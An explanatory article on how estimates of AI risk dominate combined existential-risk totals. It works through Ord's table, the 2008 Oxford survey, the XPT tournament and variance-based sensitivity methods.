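# How uncertainty about AI risk affects estimates of total existential risk

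## What is a combined existential risk estimate?

A combined existential risk estimate is a probability that humanity suffers an existential catastrophe, from any cause, by a stated date. The best-known one comes from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) put the chance at 1 in 6 over the next hundred years. The book also gives separate estimates for nuclear war, climate change, pandemics, natural disasters, advanced AI and a few looser categories. The estimate for AI is the largest, at 1 in 10. Other people's estimates of AI risk run from below one in a million to near certainty, so a combined estimate may depend mostly on its author's view of AI.

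### What the figures measure

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) describes existential risks as those that threaten the entire future of humanity. If such a risk comes true, the result is an existential catastrophe, in which humanity goes extinct or permanently loses most of its potential. A permanent collapse of civilisation would count, and so would a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, even if billions of people were still alive. A war that killed most of the world's population would not count if humanity eventually recovered.

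Extinction is the narrower idea, and forecasters usually need a cut-off for it. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 (XPT), a large forecasting exercise, defined it as a fall in the world population to below 5,000. Global catastrophe is a much broader idea, with no agreed threshold. The XPT defined it as the death of more than 10% of all people within five years. ÓhÉigeartaigh's 2025 literature review, *Extinction of the human species*, cites one definition that starts at 10 million deaths, roughly an eightieth of the XPT's threshold.

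Published totals differ in which of these outcomes they cover and in their end dates. Aird's (2020) public database of existential risk estimates lists about a dozen figures under "total risk". Ord's 17% is for existential catastrophe by 2120. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a median probability of 1% and a mean of 8% that no humans would be alive on 1 January 2100. The astronomer Martin Rees gave our present civilisation no better than even odds of surviving this century, which is not a direct estimate of extinction risk. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of extinction at 30% or more over five centuries. If the risk is the same every year, 30% over five centuries is about 7% per century, less than half of Ord's figure. Aird warns that it is often hard to tell exactly what an estimator had in mind.

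The meaning of "by 2120" depends on how a catastrophe is dated. Ord explained in an interview that he dates it to the point of no return (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris 2020, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*). If warming passed that point in 2110 and civilisation collapsed two centuries later, he would count the catastrophe as occurring by 2120. A survey question about extinction before 2100 would exclude it.

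The definitions change further when other people repeat the number. The statistician Steven Stern (2023) titled his article about Ord's figure *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*. A speech that the Australian Treasury (2026) published in May defined extinction as the complete loss of the species, with no survivors, and then gave Ord's 1 in 6 as the odds. The Generalist's podcast page, *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, refers to a "civilization-ending catastrophe", which is different again because a civilisation can end and another can follow it. Extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe, so on Ord's view its probability is at most 1 in 6 and presumably lower. The retellings about extinction therefore overstate his position.

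### Whose probability it is

Anyone can check a weather forecaster's 1 in 6 chances of rain by seeing whether it rained on about a sixth of the days she gave that figure. Stern points out that human extinction allows no such check, because it can happen only once. A few causes have a partial substitute, such as the craters on the moon, which record how often large asteroids strike. Most of the causes that matter here have no similar record, so the probability is subjective, meaning that it expresses how strongly a particular person expects the event, given what that person knows.

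Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he had "cordoned off" his subjective estimates in the table, away from the scientific figures elsewhere in the book. He thought it would be almost irresponsible to call a risk "serious" throughout a book without telling readers whether he meant one in a million or something much higher.

Stern suggests reading such numbers as a ranking, with AI above climate change and climate change above asteroids. That is a sensible way to read the list, but ranks can't be combined into a total. Anyone who uses the 1 in 6 total has to assume that the individual estimates are at least roughly right.

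Subjective probabilities are subject to both disagreement and uncertainty, which are easy to confuse. Disagreement is the spread between people's estimates. In Aird's database, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris puts the probability of existential catastrophe from AI at 50%, while James Fodor, who wrote a critique of Ord's book, puts it at 0.05%. Uncertainty is how unsure one person, or a group making a pooled judgement, is about the right estimate. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, estimated that a failure to align AI reduces the expected value of the future by about 10%, but added that he had made the number up and would give different ones if asked again.

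Uncertainty in this sense is separate from the probability itself. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and someone who has just found a bent coin may both say 50% for heads, but a run of ten heads should barely change the first person's estimate and should change the second's a lot. Individual uncertainty is also separate from disagreement between people. Two people can each be quite sure of their own figure and differ by a factor of a thousand. A group can also agree on 10% while every member is deeply unsure, especially if they have all read the same book. Aird cautions that many of the people in his database had probably seen one another's estimates, which makes their agreement weaker evidence.

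### The combining rule

Suppose there are several possible causes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. To come through the century humanity has to escape all of them. If the causes are independent, meaning that one striking makes another neither more nor less likely, the chance of escaping them all is the product of the separate chances of escape. The combined risk is whatever remains:

total = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

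Adding the probabilities is quicker and almost right when they are small. For two causes, the combined risk is p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂, where the last term corrects for futures in which both would have struck, which a plain sum counts twice. If each risk is 1 in 1,000, the correction is one in a million, which is negligible. If each is 50%, addition gives 100% instead of the correct 75%. Some AI risk estimates are large enough for this to matter. The formula also assumes that the risks are independent, and a war fought over AI would violate that assumption.

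### Ord's table

The table below applies the rule to every entry in Ord's list. The last column gives the total that would remain if one cause posed no risk and the others stayed the same.

| Cause of existential catastrophe by 2120 | Ord's estimate | Total without this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 8.7% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 15.0% |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | 15.0% |
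| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 16.2% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 17.8% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 17.8% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 17.8% |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 17.8% |
| All natural risks (asteroids, supervolcanoes, exploding stars) | 1 in 10,000 | 17.8% |
| **All causes together** | **1 in 6 (stated)** | **17.8% (by the rule)** |

"Anthropogenic" means caused by people. The "other" row covers various risks, including nanotechnology and dystopian scenarios, and "unforeseen" means dangers nobody has thought of yet.

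The rule gives 17.8%, or 1 in 5.6, which rounds to Ord's 1 in 6. Adding the risks would give 19.0%, closer to 1 in 5. Removing AI cuts the total by about half, to 8.7%. The drop is 9.1 points rather than the full 10 because in some futures where AI would cause an existential catastrophe, another risk would cause one anyway. Removing nuclear war instead would leave the total at 17.8% after rounding.

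Ord got his AI estimate by multiplying two guesses. He told Wiblin and colleagues that there is about a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century and, if that happens, a 20% chance that humanity does not stay in charge of its own future. He calculated his nuclear estimate the same way, from a 5% chance of full-scale war and a 2% chance that such a war would end human potential.

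Ord's total of 1 in 6 already includes a belief about future policy. He puts the risk at about 1 in 3 if the world carries on as it is, then halves it because he expects people to respond as the dangers become harder to ignore. He expects this response most for AI and engineered pandemics. A reader who shared all of Ord's views about the technology but expected a weaker response should therefore arrive at a higher number.

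Ord warned that the numbers in the table are meant to show "the right order of magnitude, rather than a more precise probability", and that each could easily be three times higher or lower. Changing the nuclear war estimate by a factor of three in either direction keeps the total between 17.8% and 18.0%, while doing the same to the AI estimate gives totals from 11.8% to 36.1%. Four years later, in *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord declined to issue new figures, saying that he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that none had moved that far. He thought climate risk had gone down and nuclear risk had gone up, but saw no clear direction for pandemics or AI. By the arithmetic above, the climate and nuclear changes would barely affect the total.

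In *The Precipice*, Ord wrote that because the risks differ so much in size, the total depends heavily on his figures for the largest few, and that people understand those risks less well than most of the others. Aird's database allows a rough check of how much the AI estimate matters. Replacing Ord's AI estimate with Fodor's 0.05%, and leaving the rest of his table unchanged, gives a total of 8.8%. Using Shlegeris's 50% instead gives 54%. The estimate for engineered pandemics has a smaller effect. The total is 15.0% with the database's lowest figure for a comparable risk, 0.0001% from a 2015 report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong, and 17.8% with the highest, which is Ord's own.

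The highest pandemic estimate is more than 30,000 times the lowest, compared with 1,000 times for AI. Yet the pandemic estimates shift the total by less than three percentage points, while the AI estimates shift it by more than 45. The check is crude because it uses the extremes of an informal list, Fodor estimated the risk from only one route to an AI catastrophe, and Pamlin and Armstrong used their own definition of the outcome. But the gap between 45 points and three is too wide for those problems to explain.

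### An earlier total, with AI level with nanotechnology

AI stood out less in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), which reported an informal survey of participants at a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford in July 2008. Their median estimates of the probability of human extinction before 2100 were 5% from superintelligent AI, 5% from weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, 4% from all wars, 2% from the biggest engineered pandemic and 1% from nuclear wars. The medians were lower for a nanotechnology accident (0.5%), a natural pandemic (0.05%) and nuclear terrorism (0.03%). The median for extinction from any cause was 19%.

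The rule combines these entries into 15.6%, leaving out nuclear wars because "all wars" already covers them. Removing either AI or nanotechnology weapons alone lowers this to 11.1%. The stated 19% is higher, which is not necessarily a mistake. The list was not meant to be complete, and respondents added other risks, such as totalitarian world government and climate-induced disasters. Medians also don't combine exactly, because different respondents often give the median answer to different questions.

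The respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI would kill at least a billion people was 5%, the same as their median for extinction from AI. For nuclear wars, the two medians were 10% and 1%. The respondents seem to have thought that most nuclear wars that killed a billion people would leave survivors, but that an AI disaster on that scale probably wouldn't.

Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". Some of the blank answers they dropped may have meant zero, and leaving those out would push the medians up. They also suspected unpacking bias, the tendency to give a danger a higher total probability when it is split into named parts. The respondents were people who had travelled to a conference on global catastrophes, so they were unlikely to be a random sample, even of experts.

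ÓhÉigeartaigh remarks that Ord's total is close to the survey's 19%, and that both are subjective. Their closeness gives little reason to trust either figure. Ord estimates the risk of existential catastrophe by 2120, while the survey estimates the risk of extinction by 2100. The two are also hardly independent, since Ord later worked at the institute that published the survey. The similar totals also combine different estimates of individual risks. Ord's estimate for AI is twice the survey's. Nanotechnology weapons were tied for the largest risk in the 2008 survey, but in 2020 Ord included them in a miscellaneous category to which he gave 2% in total.

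## How can one risk's share of the uncertainty be measured?

The total in Ord's table was 8.8% with Fodor's AI figure and 54% with Shlegeris's. That comparison was a crude sensitivity analysis, an attempt to find which inputs to a calculation are responsible for the uncertainty in its result. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes this from uncertainty analysis, which measures only how uncertain the result is. Finding that forecasters' totals range from 5% to 50% is uncertainty analysis. Attributing most of that range to AI requires sensitivity analysis, either by changing one estimate while holding the others fixed or by dividing up the variance of the total.

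### Changing one estimate at a time

Ord's estimates range from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000, so a fair comparison has to vary them all by the same rule. For each risk in turn, the table multiplies and divides the odds by ten, keeps the other eight risks at Ord's figures, and recalculates the total with the combining rule. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so AI's 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Ten times those odds is 10 to 9, or 52.6%, and a tenth of them is 1 to 90, or 1.1%. The rule uses odds because multiplying AI's probability by ten would make it a certainty.

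| Estimate changed | Total if its odds are a tenth of Ord's | Total if its odds are ten times Ord's |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 9.7% | 56.8% |
| Engineered pandemics | 15.3% | 36.8% |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 15.3% | 36.8% |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 16.3% | 30.4% |
| Nuclear war, climate change or other environmental damage (each) | 17.8% | 18.6% |
| Natural pandemics or all other natural risks (each) | 17.8% | 17.9% |

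Varying AI's odds moves the total by about 47 percentage points, compared with about 21 for engineered pandemics and less than one for nuclear war. Raising AI's odds adds 39 points to Ord's total of 17.8%, while lowering them subtracts only 8, because AI contributes only about 9 points to that total.

The rule for combining risks gives AI little extra weight. If any one estimate rises by a percentage point, the total rises by one point multiplied by the chance of escaping all the other causes, which comes to 0.91 points for AI and 0.82 for nuclear war. AI adds much more uncertainty because the same proportional change in odds changes its estimate by many more points. Varying the odds from a tenth of Ord's figure to ten times it changes the AI estimate by 51 points and the nuclear estimate by one. Nuclear war's odds would have to vary by a factor of about 1,300 in each direction to change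 the total as much as this tenfold variation in AI's odds does.

So a risk's share of the uncertainty depends on the size of each risk and the range the analyst allows it, and giving every risk the same range is itself a choice. If AI's odds vary only by Ord's factor of three while those of engineered pandemics still vary by ten, AI moves the total by just under 20 percentage points, slightly less than pandemics do. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a commentary on the book, includes the half-joking response "Only a factor of 3?!", and the thousandfold gap between Fodor's and Shlegeris's estimates gives that response some support. But the analyst still has to justify the choice of range separately from this arithmetic.

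Changing one estimate at a time also misses what happens when several are wrong together. Saltelli and colleagues call the method "perfunctory" unless the model is linear, meaning that a change in one input has the same effect whatever the values of the others. The combining rule is close to linear only while the risks are small. Multiplying the odds for AI by ten adds 39 percentage points to the total, and doing the same for engineered pandemics adds 19. Making both changes together brings the total to 66.7%, less than the figure of about 76% from adding the two increases separately, because two risks of that size overlap a good deal.

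Saltelli and colleagues use geometry to show how much of the input space goes unexplored when an analysis varies one input at a time. The possible values of three inputs form a cube, with the best guess at its centre. Moving one input at a time from there reaches the middle of each face but never a corner. With ten inputs, such moves stay inside a region that is about a quarter of one percent of the whole space. The problem is nearly as bad with Ord's nine entries, and the neglected corners matter here because they represent forecasters who think every risk is high or every risk is low.

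### Varying everything at once

The alternative is to let all the inputs vary together and then divide the variance of the result among them. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it is a measure of spread that gives extra weight to values far from the middle. The standard tools for dividing it are Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. For a cause with probability pᵢ, the first-order index is:

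Sᵢ = Var(E[total | pᵢ]) / Var(total)

To calculate the top line, we fix pᵢ at each of its possible values in turn, average the total over everything else, and take the variance of those averages. Saltelli and colleagues describe the measure more simply, as the fraction of the variance we would expect to lose if we could fix the input.

Suppose that AI risk and engineered pandemic risk are each equally likely to be at the bottom or the top of the ranges used above, independently of the other, and that Ord's other figures are exactly right. The four possible totals are 6.9% with both low, 30.6% with only pandemics high, 55.4% with only AI high, and 66.7% with both high. The totals average 18.7% when AI is low and 61.1% when it is high. The variance of those two averages is 84% of the variance of the four totals, so AI's first-order index is 0.84. The index for pandemics is 0.14. The remaining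 0.02 is interaction, which arises because the two risks overlap. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) defines both this Sobol index and a second one that also includes all the interactions an input takes part in. AI's second index is 0.86.

This improves on moving one estimate at a time because it yields a share and accounts for overlap. The result still depends on the ranges and on how likely each value within them is. The method also needs the inputs to be independent. If they are, the variance can be split in only one way, as *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) explains, and the indices, including those for interactions, add up to one. The indices may overstate or understate each input's contribution when inputs are correlated, according to the guide *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical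 models using R* (2022). This is a problem for existential risk because people who give high estimates for AI tend to give high estimates for other causes too.

### A case with three forecasters

When the estimates come from different people, a simpler formula shows where the difficulty lies. If the risks are small enough to add, then:

Var(total) ≈ the sum of the variances of the separate estimates + twice the sum of their covariances

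Covariance measures how the estimates of two risks vary together. To calculate it for AI and nuclear war, we subtract the average AI estimate from each forecaster's AI estimate, do the same for nuclear war, multiply each forecaster's two differences, and average the products over all the forecasters. The covariance is positive if forecasters who give high estimates for one risk tend to give high estimates for the other.

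Here are three invented forecasters, with every figure a percentage.

| Forecaster | AI | Nuclear war | Engineered pandemics | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| B | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| C | 20 | 1 | 3 | 24 |

The exact combining rule would give totals of 0.3%, 4.5% and 23.2%, so adding the risks is accurate enough. The average AI estimate is 7.7%. The three forecasters' estimates are 7.6 points below it, 4.7 below it and 12.3 above it, so their variance, the average of the squares of those distances, is 77.0. The variance of the totals is 106.6, so the variance of the AI estimates is 72% of the variance of the totals.

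The covariance of AI with pandemics, counted twice, contributes 21.0, and that of AI with nuclear war contributes 6.1. Together they make up 25% of the total variance. The terms that don't involve AI (the variances of pandemics and nuclear war, and the covariance between them) make up about 2%.

The 25% exists only because C's estimates are high both for AI and for the other causes. It would vanish if all three forecasters agreed about AI, and also if they agreed about nuclear war and pandemics. Adding it to the 72%, and saying that AI accounts for 97% or 98% of the spread, would assign all of this shared part to AI. The numbers don't show whether C's view of AI made C more pessimistic about war, whether the reverse happened, or whether C is pessimistic in general. Any rule for assigning the shared part to one cause is a convention, and different conventions give very different shares.

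| Convention | AI | Pandemics | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only the cause's own variance | 72% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Count all the variance that would vanish if everyone agreed on this cause | 98% | 22% | 7% |
| Covariance of the cause with the total | 85% | 12% | 3% |
| Shapley value of variance explained | 33% | 33% | 33% |

If a cause's share includes only the variance it produces on its own, the shares leave out about a quarter of the total variance, which the causes produce jointly. A share can instead include all the variance that would vanish if that cause were fixed, but this counts the joint part twice, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

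The other two rows both come from the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing what a team produces among its members. Each member's share is the average of what they add when they join, taken over every possible order of joining. Colini-Baldeschi, Scarsini and Vaccari (2016), in *Variance Allocation and Shapley Value*, proposed using it to divide the variance of a sum whose parts depend on one another. They had in mind investors who want to know how much of a portfolio's risk each holding contributes. For a sum, the shares are easy to calculate. As *Portfolio risk allocation through Shapley value* (2021) explains, each part's share is its covariance with the total, which splits every shared piece equally between the two causes. That is why AI's 85% lies halfway between 72% and 98%.

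Owen and Prieur point out that a share can be negative under an equal split. If A had given 1% for nuclear war and C had given 0.1%, the nuclear estimates would bring the totals closer together, and nuclear war's share would be about −3%. That negative share describes the spread between these three people's estimates and doesn't mean that nuclear war is a well-understood risk.

Owen and Prieur prefer to apply the Shapley value to a different quantity, the amount of variance that a set of inputs *explains*, in the sense of letting someone predict the result. These shares are never negative, but they are useless in the three-forecaster case. Anyone told that a forecaster put nuclear war at 0.5% could identify the forecaster as B and so know the total exactly. The same is true of the other causes, so each one explains all the variance on its own and the Shapley value gives each a third.

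Owen and Prieur give a more extreme example, in which one input has a million times the weight of another in the formula but the two always move together. They accept giving both equal shares, since either one predicts the result perfectly. This is reasonable if the aim is prediction, but for existential risk it would mean that estimates of asteroid risk, which add almost nothing to anyone's total, could receive a large share just because they rise and fall with estimates of AI risk. Covariance with the total suits the question better, and reporting it alongside the 72% and the 98% shows how much the answer depends on the convention.

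Whichever convention is used, the highest AI estimate has a very large influence on the result, because variance squares each estimate's distance from the mean. Without C, AI's own variance falls from 72% of the total to 48%. A variance share describes a particular group of forecasters, and adding one more pessimist could change it noticeably.

### Percentage points and orders of magnitude

All the shares above measure gaps in percentage points. Researchers often describe disagreement as a ratio instead, or in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Switching from percentage points to ratios can reverse the ranking of the causes.

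Suppose one person puts the risk from asteroids at 1 in 10 million and the risk from AI at 10%, while another puts them at 1 in 10,000 and 20%. Their estimates differ by a factor of 1,000 for asteroids and a factor of two for AI, so by ratio, they disagree far more about asteroids. In percentage points, however, the gap is less than 0.01 for asteroids and 10 for AI. If they agree about everything else, their estimates of total risk will differ by roughly 10 points, almost all of it because of AI.

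The total behaves this way because it is close to a sum of probabilities, so the same ratio between two estimates can change it by different amounts. A tenfold increase from 0.1% to 1% adds about 0.9 percentage points, while one from 5% to 50% adds as much as 45. Measuring the effect on the total therefore requires converting the ratio into percentage points.

Ratios are still the better measure for some purposes. A government deciding what to spend on tracking asteroids should care a great deal whether the risk is 1 in 10 million or 1 in 10,000, since the expected benefit differs a thousandfold. Ratios can also matter to someone whose total is low. Forecaster A has a total of 0.3%, with a third from each cause. If A accepted C's 1% for nuclear war, A's total would quadruple, but it would rise by less than one percentage point and the spread of the group's estimates would hardly change.

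### Disagreement between people and uncertainty within them

The three invented forecasters each gave one number per cause, so the variance in the example is entirely disagreement and leaves out each person's own uncertainty. A statistical identity called the law of total variance joins the two:

total variance = average of the variances within each person's own range + variance of people's central estimates

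*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to forecasts about AI. It reports the first three rounds of LEAP, a repeated survey of 339 experts run by the Forecasting Research Institute. On many questions, each expert gave a middle forecast, a lower one that they thought the outcome had a 25% chance of falling below, and a higher one that they thought it had a 25% chance of exceeding. The researchers fitted a curve to each expert's answers, combined the curves into one distribution, and split its variance. Across all the questions with such ranges, uncertainty within each expert accounted for 49% of the variance and disagreement between experts for 51%.

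The proportion of the variance that comes from each expert's own uncertainty, rather than from disagreement between experts, differs by question. It was 65% for the share of American work hours assisted by generative AI in 2025, 53% for the same share in 2030, and 41% for the share of new drug sales that will come from AI-discovered drugs in 2027. The experts described only the middle half of their range, so fitting the curves involved some guesswork about the tails, to which variance is especially sensitive.

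A later study by an overlapping team, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), found a different balance. The team asked economists to forecast growth, employment, inequality and similar quantities, this time including the 10th and 90th percentiles. Each economist's own uncertainty made up roughly 80% of the variance, ranging from about 60% for labour force participation in 2050 to 93% for median household income in 2030. The team dropped between 11% and 21% of the economists' fitted distributions, depending on the question, because the answers for different scenarios were inconsistent with each other. Even so, the gap between 49% and about 80% is too wide to treat an even split as a general rule.

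None of the LEAP questions in those rounds was about existential risk, and the method is hard to apply to it. An expert can sensibly give a range for the share of work hours that AI will assist, but extinction either happens or doesn't, so surveys usually ask for a single probability. To measure each person's uncertainty, a survey would also have to ask something like how far they expect their estimate to move after a month of study. A variance share calculated from single probabilities is AI's share of the *disagreement* about the total. AI's share of the uncertainty could be larger or smaller, depending on whether people are less sure of their AI estimates than of their other ones.

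## Do estimates of AI risk differ more than estimates of other risks?

Comparing the spread of estimates for AI and other causes requires people who answered the same questions about several causes at the same time. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) is the main source of such answers. Its experts and superforecasters disagreed more about AI than about any other cause in percentage points, but in orders of magnitude they disagreed almost as much about nuclear war as about AI.

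### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the XPT from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general, and the others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-run forecasting questions. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. But her tables show that 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so she seems to have swapped the two figures, which would mean there were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts.

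Participants estimated the chance of catastrophe and extinction from several causes by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and answered dozens of shorter-run questions. Over four stages, they wrote out their reasons, discussed them in teams and revised their forecasts. The institute gave prizes for good written reasons. Forecasts for dates after 2030 would take too long to check, so the institute used reciprocal scoring for them, which rewards people for correctly predicting what the other experts and superforecasters will answer.

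The forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The estimates of AI risk may well have moved since then.

### The gap between experts and superforecasters

The table gives the median answers for 2100. As in the first section, a catastrophe kills more than 10% of all people within five years, and extinction leaves fewer than 5,000 alive.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
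|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% | 9.9 | 5.6 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 11 | 2.2 |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2.6 | 7.9 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.5 | 7.4 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 5 | 6 |

For catastrophe, the gap between the two groups' estimates of AI risk is about 90% as large as the gap between their estimates of total risk. For extinction, it is only about half as large. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* also reports that, in percentage points, the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war.

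In relative terms, the experts and superforecasters disagreed about nuclear war almost as much as about AI. The experts' estimate of extinction risk was 7.9 times the superforecasters' for AI and 7.4 times for nuclear war. But the gap for nuclear war was only half a percentage point, so it contributes much less to the difference between their estimates of total risk.

AI can also account for most of the disagreement without being the largest risk. The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, nearly twice their figure for AI. But their total differs from the experts' by 11 points, and the two groups differ by about 10 points on AI alone.

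That comparison is only approximate, because the medians for separate causes don't generally add up to the median for total risk. Suppose each of three forecasters gives a different one of three causes a 5% risk and the other two 0.1% each. The median for every cause is 0.1%, so the medians add up to 0.3%, yet every forecaster's own total is about 5.2%. Forecasters in the XPT estimated total risk separately, and their medians don't add up either. The superforecasters' medians for extinction were 0.38% from AI, 0.074% from nuclear war, 0.012% from engineered and natural pathogens together, and 0.0043% from natural causes. These add up to 0.47%, less than half of the 1% they gave for extinction from any cause. They may have had other causes in mind, but the medians aren't enough to determine how much of the difference that explains.

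The expert column also mixes different groups, since the AI rows come from about 30 AI specialists and the rows for any cause cover experts from all the fields. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the XPT's estimates of AI extinction by field. The median was 3% among AI experts, 2% among nuclear and biological experts, and 4.75% among experts on existential risk in general. Using the nuclear and biological experts' 2% would shrink the AI gap to 1.6 points, about a third of the gap on total extinction risk. Using the general experts' 4.75% would raise it to 4.4 points, nearly nine-tenths of the total gap.

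The groups were also small. Grace and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts' median. The interval shows how much the median might change with a different sample of similar people. With a median of 0.49%, the AI experts would hardly differ from the superforecasters, and with a median of 10%, the gap on AI risk would be almost twice the gap on total risk. So "about half" is a very rough figure for extinction.

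The choice of date matters as well, and here the two measures move in opposite directions.

| Extinction from AI by | Superforecasters | AI experts | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.02 | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 1.1 | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 2.6 | 8 |

The ratio between the groups' estimates shrinks from 200 to 8 as the date moves further away, while the gap in percentage points grows more than a hundredfold. Whether forecasters disagree more about the near future or the distant future therefore depends on the measure. For a combined estimate of risk this century, the percentage-point gap in 2100 matters most.

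### Pessimists about one risk tend to be pessimists about others

The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants' estimates were highly correlated across causes, so those who gave higher figures for AI also tended to give higher figures for biological risks and nuclear weapons. Part of the spread in their totals must therefore be shared between causes, as with the three invented forecasters in the previous section. If that part comes from differences in general pessimism, resolving the debate about AI would not remove all of the disagreement about total risk.

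Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that, after four months of argument in the XPT, neither the experts nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other group's views. They suspect that people were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed. *the extinction tournament*, an outside summary of the XPT, says the original hope was that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would together produce agreed estimates.

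The format may partly explain why participants failed to agree. Several described their experience in the comments under the institute's announcement. One recalled teams of a dozen mostly anonymous people, hastily written notes, and feedback that often took more than a week to arrive, by which time the participant had forgotten the details. Another had wanted calls in which people could examine each other's assumptions. These accounts make the failure to agree weaker evidence that argument cannot resolve the disagreement.

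Part of the gap may also come from recruitment rather than expertise. According to the same discussion, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about existential risk is common among effective altruists. 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. Other specialists in the same fields might have given quite different answers.

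### The individual answers

The individual answers, which the institute made public, are much further apart than the medians. Among the 88 superforecasters, the highest estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate.

Most of those 11 orders of magnitude hardly affect anyone's estimate of total risk. Half of the superforecasters gave 0.38% or less. Since no estimate can exceed 100%, the estimates in that lower half must span at least eight of the 11 orders of magnitude, but no two of them can differ by more than 0.38 percentage points.

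The 29 AI experts gave higher answers. Apart from two very low outliers, their answers were spread fairly evenly between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty. That is only about three orders of magnitude, but it covers almost the whole range from 0% to 100%. The answers of the 15 experts on existential risk in general differed by only one or two orders of magnitude.

Measuring the spread of the answers' logarithms is a fairer way to compare causes, because it counts every tenfold difference equally. By that measure, the superforecasters disagreed only somewhat more about AI than about nuclear war or natural risks. Their answers for nuclear extinction clustered around 1 in 1,000, with one outlier at 1 in a trillion. The AI experts' answers about AI were about as spread out as the superforecasters' once the two outliers are included. The AI experts disagreed more than the superforecasters about nuclear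 war and slightly less about natural risks.

Estimates of zero cause a problem for this method because zero has no logarithm. Leaving them out of the standard deviation understates how much people disagreed, and replacing them with a tiny number makes the spread depend on the number chosen. Measuring the spread in percentage points avoids the problem, since zero and 1 in a trillion are practically the same on that scale. Question wording can also change very small estimates by orders of magnitude, which is another reason to be cautious about interpreting differences between them.

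The nuclear experts were an exception. Their answers about nuclear war were slightly more spread out than their answers about AI, even on the logarithmic scale. There were only 14 of them, so one or two people could have produced the difference.

There are also two different figures for nuclear experts' median estimate of extinction from nuclear war by 2100. The table above uses 0.55%, the figure for domain experts quoted in the discussion under the institute's announcement, but a separate calculation from the individual answers gives 3%. The 3% doesn't fit the institute's summary, which says that experts and superforecasters were closest on nuclear war. If it were right, they would be 2.9 points apart on extinction from nuclear war, more than the 2.6 points on AI. The 3% may come from the wrong question, since nuclear and biological experts gave a median of 2% for extinction from AI. The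 0.55% is the better figure to use. The finding that nuclear experts were unusually divided about nuclear war deserves some extra caution, because it comes from the same calculation as the 3%.

### A case where the two measures disagree

The forecasting group Samotsvety published a smaller comparison in 2024. Seven of its members estimated the chance that various disasters would directly kill more than a million people in a single year within the next decade. This threshold is far below both an existential catastrophe and the XPT's 10% of humanity, but the list covers an unusual range of causes. The table shows some of the lowest and highest answers.

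| Cause of a million deaths in a year | Lowest | Highest | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1% | 40% | 39 | 40 |
| War | 18% | 40% | 22 | 2.2 |
| Natural pandemic | 10% | 30% | 20 | 3 |
| Biological weapons | 2% | 2.5% | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Simulation shutdown | 0.001% | 3% | 3 | 3,000 |
| Alien invasion | 0.00000025% | 0.1% | 0.1 | 400,000 |

By ratio, the forecasters disagreed most about alien invasion, where the highest estimate was 400,000 times the lowest. The next largest ratio was for simulation shutdown, the idea that the world is a computer simulation that somebody might switch off. The ratio for AI was much smaller than either. In percentage points, the forecasters disagreed most about AI, by a wide margin, and least about alien invasion.

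War and AI have the same highest estimate, 40%, so their ranges differ only at the lower end. No forecaster thought a war on this scale less than 18% likely, and the history of the last century helps to explain why. One forecaster started from the two world wars, and another used data on war deaths from 1400 to 2000. Forecasters had no such record for AI to raise the lowest estimates.

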